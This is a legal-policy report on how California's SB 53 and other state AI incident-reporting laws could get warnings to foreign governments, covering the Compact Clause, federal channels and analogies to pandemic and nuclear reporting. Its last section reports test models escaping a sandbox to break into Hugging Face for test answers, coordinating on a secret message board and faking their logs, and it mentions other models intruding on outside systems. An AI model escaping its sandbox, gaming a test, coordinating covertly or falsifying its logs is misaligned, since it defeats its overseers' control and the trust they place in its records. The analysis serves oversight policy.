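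Shubb found none of the classic signs of a compact either. The agreement did not oblige either side to pass any law, and a government anywhere in the world could apply to join. The nonprofit corporation that ran the auctions had no power to regulate anyone. Under the text, termination required the written consent of every party, and a departing party was to try to give 12 months' notice. But Ontario had scrapped its program in 2018 without any notice, and California had amended its own rules more than five times without consulting Quebec, so he concluded that California could leave when it wanted. The agreement also gave California no new power, because controlling air pollution was already part of its police power.

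In Article 15 of the agreement, the American state and the Canadian province also promise to keep the information they exchange confidential, even after the agreement ends. They made this promise without asking Congress, and the agreement survived both challenges. The promise matters for AI reports, though the outcome of the case didn't depend on it.

Shubb's ruling comes from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it. It also left open the broader argument that the agreement intruded on federal foreign policy. Shubb rejected it that July, according to Legal Planet's *Trump Administration's Court Challenge to California-Quebec Cap-and-Trade Agreement Again Rejected* (2020).

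### Whether foreign governments get the same test

Both sides in the Quebec case acknowledged that the Supreme Court has never expressly applied its lenient test to an agreement with a foreign power. Shubb applied it because other courts had done so. In 1917 North Dakota's highest court used it to uphold a drainage agreement with Manitoba, and in 1989 a California appeals court used it for a program that returned children to Mexico. In a 2001 memorandum, William Taft IV, the State Department's legal adviser, also suggested that the Supreme Court would probably apply the test to such agreements.

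The Constitution's wording supports this, since a single phrase covers agreements "with another State, or with a foreign Power," and it would be strange for "agreement" to mean different things in the two cases. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *California's Cap-and-Trade Agreement with Quebec* reports that most experts favor using the same test for both. It also warns that if the Supreme Court struck down the Quebec agreement, hundreds of other agreements between American states or cities and foreign governments could come into doubt.

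Not everybody accepts the exception for harmless agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Interstate Compacts* (2022) describes the clause without it, as requiring congressional approval for "any state agreement" with a foreign government. *The Elusive Foreign Compact*, a law journal article, recounts a dispute over a memorandum between Missouri and Manitoba, which both opposed transferring water between river basins. Senator Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, which stood to gain from such transfers, objected that they were a national matter, much broader than the interests of one state and one province, and that the memorandum went beyond what the Constitution allows a state to do.

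Dorgan had a local interest in the outcome, but his objection also identifies a real difference between agreements among states and agreements with foreign governments. When two states make a deal at a third's expense, the third state's senators can object. A deal with a foreign government can let that government bypass the President, which is what worried Taney. In 1978 the Supreme Court observed that Taney's opinion was "not inconsistent" with its own later rule, so a judge who shares his worry has something to cite.

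Even so, the lenient test will probably prevail, because the alternative would put many existing agreements in doubt. A judge could also apply the lenient test more strictly to agreements with foreign governments, since the test is whether an agreement may interfere with federal supremacy. An agreement about the hacking abilities of an unreleased AI model might do that, though one about wildfire crews probably wouldn't.

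### Memoranda with foreign governments

California acts as if the lenient test were settled law. In February 2026 Governor Newsom signed a climate memorandum with Ed Miliband, the British energy secretary (California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches UK climate partnership* (2026)). Two days earlier he had signed another memorandum at the Munich Security Conference, where he also met leaders from Ukraine, Germany and Spain. The California Governor's Office's press release from Munich (2026) contrasts California with a President who "abandons America's long-standing allies." Such statements may not matter much in court, even if they sound like a rival foreign policy. When the Trump administration quoted similar statements by former Governor Jerry Brown in the Quebec case, Shubb dismissed them as "typical political hyperbole" with no legal effect.

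One of California's memoranda does mention AI. Newsom signed the Governments of Denmark and California's *Memorandum of Understanding on the Establishment of a Framework for Strategic Cooperation* (2025) on August 22, 2025, five weeks before he signed SB 53. Its preamble lists AI among the technologies that both governments want to develop, and recognizes the need for a "safe, secure, and trustworthy digital future." The areas of cooperation include emerging technologies and cyber resilience. The two governments may hold dialogues on technology governance, digital safety and cybersecurity practices, and they are to name contacts for exchanging information. KQED's *California and Denmark Sign ‘Comprehensive’ Agreement on Climate and Tech* (2025) reports that Denmark's foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, called the memorandum the most comprehensive agreement his country had made with any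 American state.

The memorandum creates no legally binding rights or obligations. Neither side's commitments depend on what the other does, and either may end the arrangement by written notice. These terms address two of the classic signs of a compact so directly that whoever drafted them probably had the case law in mind.

However, it would not get an incident report to Copenhagen. It doesn't mention such reports, and everything done under it must comply with existing law, including SB 53. The coordinators are Denmark's consulate in Silicon Valley and California's Office of Business and Economic Development, and the text gives Cal OES no role. In an emergency, it would help mainly because officials on each side would already know whom to call.

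### Emergency agreements with Canadian provinces

States that wanted firmer arrangements for disasters have sometimes asked Congress for its consent. The agreement closest to this subject is the State and Province Emergency Management Assistance Memorandum of Understanding, to which Congress consented in *Public Law 112-282* (2013). The resolution names ten states, including New York and Illinois but not California, and the provinces of Alberta, Manitoba, Ontario and Saskatchewan. Under Article X, the agreement takes effect for each named state or province only when that state or province executes or adopts the text. The North Dakota Department of Emergency Services describes the law as having "allowed" the listed states to take part.

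The agreement covers some warnings by states that have adopted it. It applies to technological hazards and manmade disasters as well as natural ones, which is broad enough to include an AI system attacking hospitals. Members may share their analyses of hazards and help with "alerts, notifications, and warnings" for communities next to their borders or across them. New York could reasonably rely on this to warn Ontario. But the drafters were clearly thinking of floods and chemical leaks, which cross a border at a particular place. A cyberattack can just as easily reach a hospital a thousand miles from the border, and the provision on warnings doesn't mention communities that far away. The agreement also doesn't override a state's own confidentiality rules.

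The 2013 agreement doesn't cover the hospital in Montreal, unless Quebec has joined since. Quebec belongs to a similar arrangement with the six New England states, which Congress approved in *Public Law 110-171* (2007), but California, New York and Illinois are not among its named members. *Public Law 105-381* doesn't name California as a signatory of the Pacific Northwest agreement with British Columbia and Yukon either.

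California does belong to one body with Canadian members, a firefighting compact of western states, provinces and territories that it joined in September 2025. The California Governor's Office's *California joins forces with Northwest Wildland Fire Fighting Compact* (2025) presented the move as a response to federal cuts to the Forest Service. Members of such compacts can share information and technology as well as crews, according to the National Association of State Foresters' *Hawaii Becomes 11th Member of Northwest Firefighting Compact*. But the compact's purpose is fighting wildfires, so California can use it when smoke is heading for British Columbia, but not when a rogue AI model threatens the province.

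### The Logan Act

People who object to unofficial contacts with foreign governments often bring up the Logan Act. Congress passed it in 1799, after a Pennsylvania doctor named George Logan sailed to France on a private peace mission. Under the act, a US citizen can be imprisoned for up to three years for corresponding with a foreign government, without US authority, in order to influence it in a dispute with the United States or to "defeat the measures of the United States."

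The act is still in force, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Logan Act* (2020), a legal opinion for the Attorney General, defends it as constitutional. But no one has been convicted under the act. The opinion identifies two indictments, neither of which went to trial. In 1803 a grand jury charged a Kentucky farmer over a newspaper article that favored an alliance between France and an independent American West. In 1852 another grand jury charged Jonas Levy, who had urged the President of Mexico to reject a treaty with the United States.

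The act contains no exception for state officials, so they can't assume it applies only to private citizens. In a 1956 dissent, Justice Stanley Reed even read it as a limit on the states themselves. The intent requirement protects officials here, because someone who tells Montreal how to stop an attack on its hospitals isn't taking Canada's side in a dispute with the United States.

The case would be harder if the President had decided to keep an incident secret from a particular country during a trade dispute over AI, and a state official sent the report there to frustrate that decision. The words about defeating the measures of the United States might then apply. An official worried about this could ask the State Department for permission, which it has given to individuals before.

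### Four ways to warn another country

In the hospital case, a state has four options, which become riskier in roughly the following order.

Cal OES could publish a warning on its website telling hospitals everywhere which software flaw the model was exploiting. Neither the treaty ban nor the Compact Clause applies, because the state would not be making an agreement with a foreign partner. The Logan Act requires correspondence with a foreign government, and a web page addressed to everybody hardly counts as correspondence. State law affects only the warning's content. Posting the developer's report itself would be hard to reconcile with any of the three transmission clauses, since none of them lists the public as a recipient. In New York, for example, DFS can probably send a report to the French government but can't put it online. Describing the flaw in the state's own words avoids most of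 this difficulty. The bigger drawback is that criminals can read the warning too and may exploit the flaw before hospitals have fixed it.

A telephone call warning Canada's cybersecurity agency would avoid that problem. A one-way warning isn't an agreement even by Taney's definition, because nobody in Canada has agreed to anything. His remark about cutting off all communication would rule out the call, but it never had majority support and cannot be reconciled with the overseas offices and trade delegations that states have run for years.

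The call could become an agreement if the official asked the Canadians to promise secrecy before hearing the details and they agreed. Taney would have required the consent of Congress. Under the lenient test the state wouldn't need it, because the promise gives the state no new power and the official can hang up at any time. State confidentiality law is therefore the tighter limit on a call. Officials in California and Illinois can probably describe the danger but not read out the report, while DFS can probably do both. If California officials learned of the danger from an internal-use summary, the state's need-to-know rule might bar them from even describing it.

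A non-binding memorandum would turn single calls into a routine, with named contacts, a common format for warnings and an understanding about secrecy. It would also raise a real Compact Clause issue, because the two governments would have a written understanding. A court that followed Taney would strike the memorandum down, but one that followed Shubb would almost certainly find that it didn't need Congress's consent if the drafters copied the terms of the Denmark memorandum. The federal government could also challenge a memorandum more easily than a phone call, because it would have a signed document to sue over.

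California's own law would block most of this before a federal court considered it. The Governor may sign a memorandum, but it can't add foreign governments to the list in SB 53, so unless the legislature amended the act, the memorandum could cover only warnings in the state's own words. The same is probably true in Illinois. DFS is in a better position because it may write rules about sharing plans and could sign a memorandum that follows them. Any state would also need to check that it could keep anything the other government sent back confidential. For example, SB 53's public-records exemption covers reports from developers and whistleblowers, and it isn't clear that a confidential report from a French ministry would qualify.

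In a binding exchange agreement, New York might promise to send France every report of a loss-of-control incident within 24 hours, in return for the same from France. Each side's promise would depend on the other's, and neither could withdraw at will, so the agreement would have two of the classic signs of a compact. New York could argue that it gained no new power, since DFS may already send such reports, but it would lose the freedom to withhold them. If the President wanted an incident kept quiet during a negotiation, New York would have to either break its promise to France or defy the President. The Court had that kind of interference with federal supremacy in mind in 1893, so a judge would probably require the consent of Congress.

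The treaty ban probably wouldn't apply to an exchange of safety reports, which is very different from an alliance. A promise to defend each other against AI attacks would be much more like one, and if the ban applied, the consent of Congress couldn't make the promise lawful.

State law would be an obstacle to a binding agreement even in New York. The legislature let DFS share reports "at their discretion," and an agency can't normally sign away discretion the legislature has given it. New York's legislature would have to approve the agreement first, and California's would have to rewrite the transmission clause.

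If Congress did consent, the agreement would be much more legally secure. The Supreme Court has held that congressional consent turns a compact between states into federal law, and the same reasoning should extend to an agreement with a foreign government. The state would then be carrying out federal policy instead of competing with it, although Congress could change its mind, and it expressly reserved the right to do so in 2013. States would need to ask well before any emergency, because even the 2013 agreement, which caused little controversy, took four months to get from the Senate's vote to the President's signature.

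## How a state's report could reach foreign governments through Washington

The obvious way to warn the hospitals in Montreal and Lyon is through Washington. This works only if Cal OES sends the report to a federal agency and federal officials then tell Canada and France.

### Which federal agency would get the report

None of the three state laws names a federal agency to receive reports. There are several candidates:

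- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps victims of cyberattacks and works with similar agencies abroad. It is the best fit for the hospital case.
- The FBI investigates computer crime and has agents in many US embassies, including those in Ottawa and Paris.
- CAISI knows the most about the models themselves, but it can't regulate companies or issue subpoenas. By October 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "AI."
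- The National Security Agency (NSA) has its own center for AI security and shares intelligence closely with Canada, though less closely with France.

A Cal OES official who wanted to send a report to Washington would find federal representatives in the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which runs the SB 53 portal. Under the state statute that governs it, as published by Counsel Stack, the center "shall be composed of" representatives of 16 listed organizations, including the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard.

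The same statute may also oblige California to share some of what it learns. It requires the center to coordinate closely with Homeland Security's cyber center, whose work CISA has since taken over, "including sharing cyber threat information" that comes from private companies. A developer's report that its model is breaking into hospital computers surely contains such information. But SB 53 is newer and more specific, says only that the state "may" transmit reports, and tells officials to weigh the risks first. Cal OES could comply with both laws by giving CISA the technical details of the attack at once and deciding separately whether to send the report. That approach wouldn't help with a report that involves no cyberattack, such as one about a model that deceived its developer.

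Another part of the statute could limit what California shares with the federal government. By January 1, 2027, the center must produce an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a set of procedures for sharing information about threats to and from AI systems. Any information about "cyber threat indicators or defensive measures" shared under the playbook is confidential, "notwithstanding any other law," and only state employees and approved state contractors may receive it. This includes the facts most useful to a hospital under attack, such as the addresses the model is attacking from. If a developer supplied those facts under the playbook, California might be unable to give them to CISA, although it could do so if the developer had included them in its SB 53 report.

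The legislature probably didn't intend this. In its findings for the bill that created the state playbook, published as LegiScan's *Bill Text*, it said state reporting should "complement the federal playbook," a CISA document meant for international partners as well as American ones. Cal OES could reduce the problem by writing the state playbook to keep information from SB 53 reports under SB 53's rules.

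Neither Cal OES nor any federal agency appears to have announced an agreement on sharing AI incident reports, and there is no public record of California sending one to Washington. The Cal OES page for the portal has instructions for developers on submitting reports but doesn't cover when the state will pass them on. Federal officials may well see the reports informally through the center, but a foreign government can't easily rely on informal sharing.

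Older arrangements for sharing cyber information are also weakening. *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (Governor of California, 2026) objects that President Trump's proposed 2027 budget would cut CISA by about $707 million, or roughly 30%. Federal funding for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which had monitored threats for state and local governments free of charge for more than two decades, ended in late 2025. California now pays for its public bodies' membership.

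Political disputes between a state and the White House could also keep a report from reaching foreign governments. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California announced proposals for stricter AI rules in November 2026, he accused Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to the companies. A state official who doubts that the White House will act on a report has less reason to send it, though cyber specialists in Sacramento and Washington can probably keep working together through such disputes.

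### Whether Washington could demand the report

Cal OES could withhold the report from the federal government. No federal statute requires states to hand over AI incident reports, and the President couldn't impose that duty by executive order alone. If Congress passed a law requiring it, the states could invoke the anti-commandeering doctrine, under which Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order a state government to regulate them on its behalf.

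The modern doctrine comes from New York v. United States (1992). Congress had told states to arrange for the disposal of low-level radioactive waste or take ownership of it. The Supreme Court struck down the ownership provision because both options amounted to an order to the state. Five years later, in Printz v. United States, sheriffs from Montana and Arizona challenged a federal law that made local police chiefs check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. The Court ruled 5–4 for the sheriffs and extended the doctrine from state legislatures to state and local officials.

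Printz did not decide whether Congress can require state officials to provide information to the federal government. When the government's lawyers pointed to other federal laws that made demands on state officials, Justice Antonin Scalia replied that some of these required "only the provision of information." Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote the majority needed, wrote separately to stress that the validity of such laws remained an open question, citing one under which police forces report missing children to the Justice Department.

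A federal demand for AI reports would have a decent chance of falling within this gap, because sending a copy of an existing document takes little work and doesn't make California regulate anyone. In Reno v. Condon (2000), the Court unanimously upheld a federal law on drivers' records that treated states as owners of databases. That law requires states to disclose the records for certain purposes, such as vehicle recalls. In Murphy v. NCAA (2018), a case about sports betting, the Court said that Congress doesn't commandeer states when it regulates an activity that both states and private parties engage in.

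California would reply that the background checks in Printz also mostly involved finding information, and that the Court did not accept the small burden as a reason to uphold them. California collects the reports under its own law and promises developers a confidential way to submit them. If Congress could take every report, it would be using a state program as a federal one, without paying for it or answering to the people who run it. Lower courts have disagreed about a comparable federal law, under which states may not stop their employees from sharing a person's immigration status with federal officials. A federal appeals court upheld it in 1999, but several trial judges ruled against it after Murphy.

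Congress's legally safest option would be to require everyone who holds an AI incident report, companies and states alike, to give a copy to a federal agency. Courts would be less certain to uphold a law aimed only at Cal OES and DFS. Congress could also offer states cybersecurity money on condition that they share their reports, which raises no commandeering problem as long as the condition is clear, relevant and not coercive. However, the existing cybersecurity grant program has nearly reached the end of its current funding.

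Federal investigators may not need a new law to get a state's report. If they suspect a crime, a grand jury can subpoena documents, and some agencies have their own subpoena powers. Oregon tried to make federal drug agents get a court order before seeing its confidential prescription database. In 2017 the federal appeals court for the West Coast held that the agents' statutory subpoena power preempted Oregon's rule. By the same logic, SB 53's confidentiality rules probably wouldn't defeat a valid federal subpoena. A grand jury subpoena would have a drawback for Montreal and Lyon, though, because secrecy rules limit what prosecutors may tell others, including foreign officials.

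### Going to the developer instead

The federal government can avoid these difficulties by getting the report from the developer, which wrote it and still has it. The White House has taken this approach since October 2026, when Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form and found the real one when the practice version failed to load. None of the applications went through.

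The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that companies must disclose such incidents and repair the damage. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) cites an Axios report that the task force considers this a national security obligation. But the task force's statement mentioned no penalties or means of enforcement. The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has 120 days from October 15, or until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology, and that its members did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting.

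A day after that meeting, NSA, CISA and NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, and the last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. An affected party could be a hospital in Lyon, so a company that followed the guidance might warn the hospital before any government did.

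The federal guidance is broader than SB 53 in one respect, because it covers "control incidents," in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. According to Hoefer, these count even if nobody outside the company is affected, and the guidance also provides for sharing near-misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. The visa applications would probably qualify, though they injured nobody and so probably wouldn't be reportable in California. But the guidance is mainly about training and testing. It "may also apply" to companies that deploy agents, so it is a weak basis for expecting a report about a released model that is attacking hospitals.

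No statute makes this system mandatory, but the administration has other ways to pressure companies. Michael has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against those that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. As an incentive, the task force has urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that report cyber incidents voluntarily and in good faith, according to a summary of a CSIS newsletter in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

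Two existing statutes could give federal requests more force. The Biden administration issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial readiness, that required developers of powerful models to submit reports. Trump revoked it in January 2025, but a later order could revive the requirement if Congress keeps the relevant powers in force. A 2022 law will also require companies in critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, once CISA's regulations take effect. The hospital in Oakland might have to report under that law even if the developer didn't. AI isn't its own critical infrastructure sector, but *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report that calls for making it one, with CISA as the lead agency.

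A developer that depends on Washington for export licenses and defense contracts will probably report a major incident whether or not the law requires it. In that case CISA may hear of the hospital attack before Cal OES does. But asking the developer won't reveal incidents it hasn't noticed. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company found out only in late September. The state's copy is also a useful check, because comparing the reports that the two governments received is the only way to notice that a company told Washington less than it told Sacramento.

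### The President's discretion

Once a federal agency has the report, the executive branch decides whether to tell anyone abroad. The Supreme Court wrote in United States v. Curtiss-Wright (1936) that the President alone may "speak or listen as a representative of the nation." In Zivotofsky v. Kerry (2015), the Court declined to endorse that opinion's broadest claims about presidential power and stressed that Congress also has a large role in foreign affairs, but it still described the President as best placed to conduct diplomatic contact. Congress could require the President to report AI incidents to congressional committees, but if it ordered the President to send a particular message to France, the White House would very likely object that the order was unconstitutional.

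A CISA analyst who learns of a flaw in hospital software can ordinarily warn the Canadian government the same day without asking the President. But if the incident is embarrassing, secret or useful in a negotiation, the White House can tell the analyst to wait. A hospital in France that was not warned would have no realistic way to challenge that decision in an American court.

No federal law requires anyone to forward an AI incident report to a foreign government. The closest thing to such a duty is in Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in 2015. If an intelligence agency acquires credible and specific information about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping, it must warn the intended victim or those responsible for protecting them. The directive covers foreigners, and the target can be a building or an institution. An AI attack on a French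 hospital could qualify, but it's unclear whether a killing by a runaway model is "intentional" if no person intended it. The directive is also an internal rule with exceptions, and it doesn't apply to agencies outside the intelligence community, such as CAISI.

France might also appeal to international law. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that Albania should have warned British warships of a minefield in its waters. A government that knows software in its territory endangers others arguably has a similar duty to warn them. But American courts generally don't enforce such duties without a statute, so the argument would be more useful in diplomacy than in a lawsuit by a French hospital.

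### Channels for a warning

CISA is the most direct channel. Federal law expressly authorizes it to work with international partners on cyber threats and incidents, and it regularly issues joint warnings with Canada's cybersecurity center and other foreign agencies. In the first hours of an incident, these agencies' working contacts with hospitals and software companies matter more than diplomatic rank.

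Police have another channel through the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, to which the United States, Canada and France all belong. Each member must keep a contact point available 24 hours a day. Article 26 allows a member to send another member information from its own investigations without waiting for a request, and to ask that it be kept confidential. This sharing is optional, because the article uses the word "may."

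CAISI's contacts abroad are better suited to technical questions. It belongs to a network of government AI institutes that includes those of Canada, France and Britain. In December 2025 the members adopted a new name that refers to measurement, evaluation and science, and most of their joint work is about how to test models. The network would be a good place to explain why a model has started deceiving its developer. It has no known procedure for emergencies, and someone would still have to relay a message from an AI institute to a hospital.

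The White House recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story about concerns over the center's independence. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its foreign partners may therefore learn less from it than they used to, and what it shares may depend more on political approval. The White House was already keeping its voluntary framework for testing frontier models secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was finished in August but still unreleased as of September.

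The State Department can reach any government with which the United States has relations, and it is the natural choice if a message has political consequences. Its embassies can also convey things that a technical warning can't, for example that Washington is not behind the attack. But the department needs the report first. Anthropic told the department about the visa applications because the model had used the department's website, and none of the three state laws provides for it to receive reports in the ordinary course.

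### Trade secrets, classification and export controls

An official who wants to tell France still has to consider three bodies of law.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information they receive at work, unless the law authorizes the disclosure. The penalty is up to a year in prison and dismissal. The act protects information about a company's "processes" and "operations" as well as its trade secrets, so it could cover much of an incident report. CISA can cite its statutory power to work with foreign partners as authorization, while CAISI has no equally specific authority for incidents. The easiest solution is to ask the developer for consent. Otherwise, an official can leave out the confidential parts, since a French hospital needs to know which flaw to fix and has little use for details of how the company trained its model.

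Classification could stop Washington from passing on even a short warning. The federal government may classify information under its control if disclosure could damage national security, and an agency generally needs authority under the disclosure rules, or the consent of the agency that classified the information, to share it with another country. Canada, unlike France, is in a close intelligence partnership with the United States, so Montreal might get details that Lyon would not. California's copy of the report would probably remain unclassified because it came from the company and isn't under federal control, so state officials could have more freedom to discuss the report than the federal officials who received it.

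Export controls are a limited obstacle. They restrict sending certain technical information abroad and might well cover a detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen. But federal agencies have exceptions for official business, and since 2021 the Commerce Department's rules on hacking technology have had exclusions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents. The hospital warning would easily qualify for those exclusions.

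California's public-records exemption also stops protecting the report when it reaches Washington, where the federal Freedom of Information Act applies instead. That act exempts classified material and confidential business information, so a foreign consulate that requested the report would probably get little or nothing.

### Swine flu in California, April 2009

Disease control officials in the United States have had to solve the same problem, because states run most public health work while the federal government deals with other countries. The 2009 influenza pandemic shows how quickly the system can work.

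On March 30, 2009, a ten-year-old boy in San Diego County fell ill. A clinic swabbed him for a study of a new diagnostic device, which detected influenza but couldn't identify the strain. The sample passed through laboratories in Wisconsin to the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had identified a swine flu virus by April 15. A Navy laboratory sent the CDC a sample from a nine-year-old girl in neighboring Imperial County, and on April 17 the CDC found the virus in that sample too. The children had no known contact with each other, so the virus was probably spreading between people. On April 18 the United States reported both cases to the World Health Organization (WHO). The CDC published its findings on April 21, and the WHO declared an international emergency on April 25.

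The report reached the WHO one day after the second identification. It helped that no California official had to decide whether to involve the federal government. The samples reached the CDC through research and military laboratories, and in the girl's case the CDC told the state health department what it had found. States normally report dangerous diseases to the CDC themselves, though federal law doesn't require it. State epidemiologists agree on a national list of diseases, the CDC helps pay for the work, and states often need its laboratories to identify a disease.

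The step from the CDC to the WHO was different because the United States had accepted a legal duty to report. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, each country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international emergency. The United States joined with the reservation that it would carry out its obligations in a way consistent with its federal principles. Where the duty to build up public health capacity fell to the states, the federal government would only bring it to their attention "with a favorable notice." So the federal government had to report the events it knew about, but it hadn't guaranteed that the states would tell it about all of them.

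This arrangement has since weakened. In January 2025 President Trump ordered withdrawal from the WHO, and CDC staff were told to stop communicating with it. The government rejected new amendments to the regulations that July, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. It is debatable whether the 2005 text still binds the United States, because countries outside the WHO can take part only if they notify it that they accept the rules. The CDC can still tell Canada or France about a new virus, but in practice it can now choose whether to do so. California joined the WHO's outbreak response network on its own in January 2026.

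### Stolen radioactive material

The nuclear system gives the federal government more control over the states. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates all commercial reactors, but a 1959 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act lets it hand over responsibility for many other radioactive materials to states that ask for it. About 40 states, including California, New York and Illinois, have taken it on and license hospitals, factories and construction firms that use radioactive sources.

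Suppose a thief near San Diego steals a truck containing an industrial camera that uses radioactive iridium to inspect pipes. The owner must call the state health department immediately. The state then notifies the NRC's operations center, normally within 24 hours. The NRC publishes notices of such events on its website and can alert Mexico's regulator. It can also report the theft to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps a database of lost and stolen material. Countries are supposed to inform the IAEA within about a day about events rated level 2 or higher on its seven-level scale.

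Most of that international reporting is voluntary too. But the United States is a party to a 1986 convention, adopted after the Chernobyl disaster, that requires a country to notify its neighbors and the IAEA at once if an accident could spread dangerous radiation across a border. The convention covers industrial and medical sources as well as reactors.

The NRC can require reports from California without violating the anti-commandeering doctrine because California asked to take over some of the NRC's authority. The NRC reviews each state's program every few years and can suspend the agreement or take its authority back if the program falls short. Congress could design an AI law the same way, by creating a federal reporting system and letting states run parts of it if they share the reports they receive. Until it does, a similar arrangement would be difficult because no federal agency has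 an AI reporting program to delegate.

### What the AI system lacks

Both older systems have an agreed way to decide whether an event is serious enough to report abroad, but AI has only the beginnings of one. The October 2026 guidance defines a control incident, but its definition differs from the states' and has no international standing. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information as an area for future work.

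They also have an international body with a known office to call. A French official who hears a rumor about a stolen source can ask the IAEA, which can ask the NRC. AI incidents have no equivalent body, so the official would have to guess which American agency might have heard about the hospital attack.

The flu case suggests that a legal duty on the states matters less than it seems. States send samples to the CDC because they need its help, and Cal OES may come to rely on federal experts for the same reason. Few emergency officials can tell from a short written statement whether a model has escaped its developer's control. If CAISI or the NSA could give them a reliable answer within hours, officials would have a strong reason to share reports without being told to. But an AI report, unlike a flu sample, may contain trade secrets and expose a company to lawsuits, so the company may have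 a reason to delay that a patient's doctor does not.

In the hospital case, a report could stop at any of the following points on its way to Montreal and Lyon:

1. The developer fails to notice the incident, or its lawyers conclude that it doesn't meet the state's definition.
2. The company gives its 24-hour notice to the Oakland police, who have no reason to think about France, and Cal OES hears nothing until the 15-day report.
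3. Cal OES decides that the risk to trade secrets or national security is too great, or simply doesn't get around to sending the report. If the danger appears only in an internal-use summary, the state has no express power to send it at all.
4. The report goes to a federal agency that can't act on it, such as CAISI, and nobody forwards it to CISA.
5. A federal analyst treats the attack as a domestic crime, because the state's form doesn't ask which countries are affected.
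6. Agency lawyers hold back the report while they check for classified or confidential material, and nobody prepares a shorter version that could go out immediately.
7. The White House decides to keep the incident quiet, perhaps because the model belongs to a defense contractor or because trade talks with the European Union are at a delicate stage.
8. The warning reaches a foreign ministry or an AI institute over a weekend, and nobody there knows whom to call at the hospital.

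## The 2026 OpenAI intrusion into Hugging Face: who was told and how

The first serious test of California's SB 53 came in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. OpenAI told the European Commission about the intrusion but, as far as anyone has disclosed, sent no report to California.

### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had turned off the safety filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had tried to cut them off from the open internet. The models got out anyway, worked out that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them. OpenAI had instructed them to hack, but not to leave the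 test environment or attack another company.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI admitted its part on July 21, according to Arnold and Llerena's legal commentary, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released.

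Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a fuller account in late August, after OpenAI gave them access. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that about 1,200 agents (AI systems working on their own) came across a message board that agents had secretly set up, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident.

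OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own past tests. TechTimes' *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* (2026) describes a review, begun on July 23, of about 141,000 test runs. The review found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organizations, which Anthropic attributed mainly to a misunderstanding with its testing contractor. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months, and a reporting deadline doesn't help when a company doesn't know about the incident.

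Later, Meta disclosed that its agents had also got into another organization's systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website.

### Who found out, and from whom

| | OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face | Anthropic's three intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| The victims | Hugging Face detected it | Anthropic notified them on July 27 |
| European Commission | From OpenAI, before OpenAI announced its role | From Anthropic, before its announcement |
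| The public | From Hugging Face on July 16 and OpenAI on July 21 | From Anthropic at the end of July |
| Cal OES | No publicly known report | No publicly known report |

According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. KQED doesn't name the authorities. Any of them could have told a foreign government, but none has said that it did.

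On August 10, Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of Cal OES, testified to the Assembly's privacy committee that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His testimony doesn't rule out a voluntary report by OpenAI, but outsiders can't easily check because incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Even the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

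### Why the intrusion fell below the threshold

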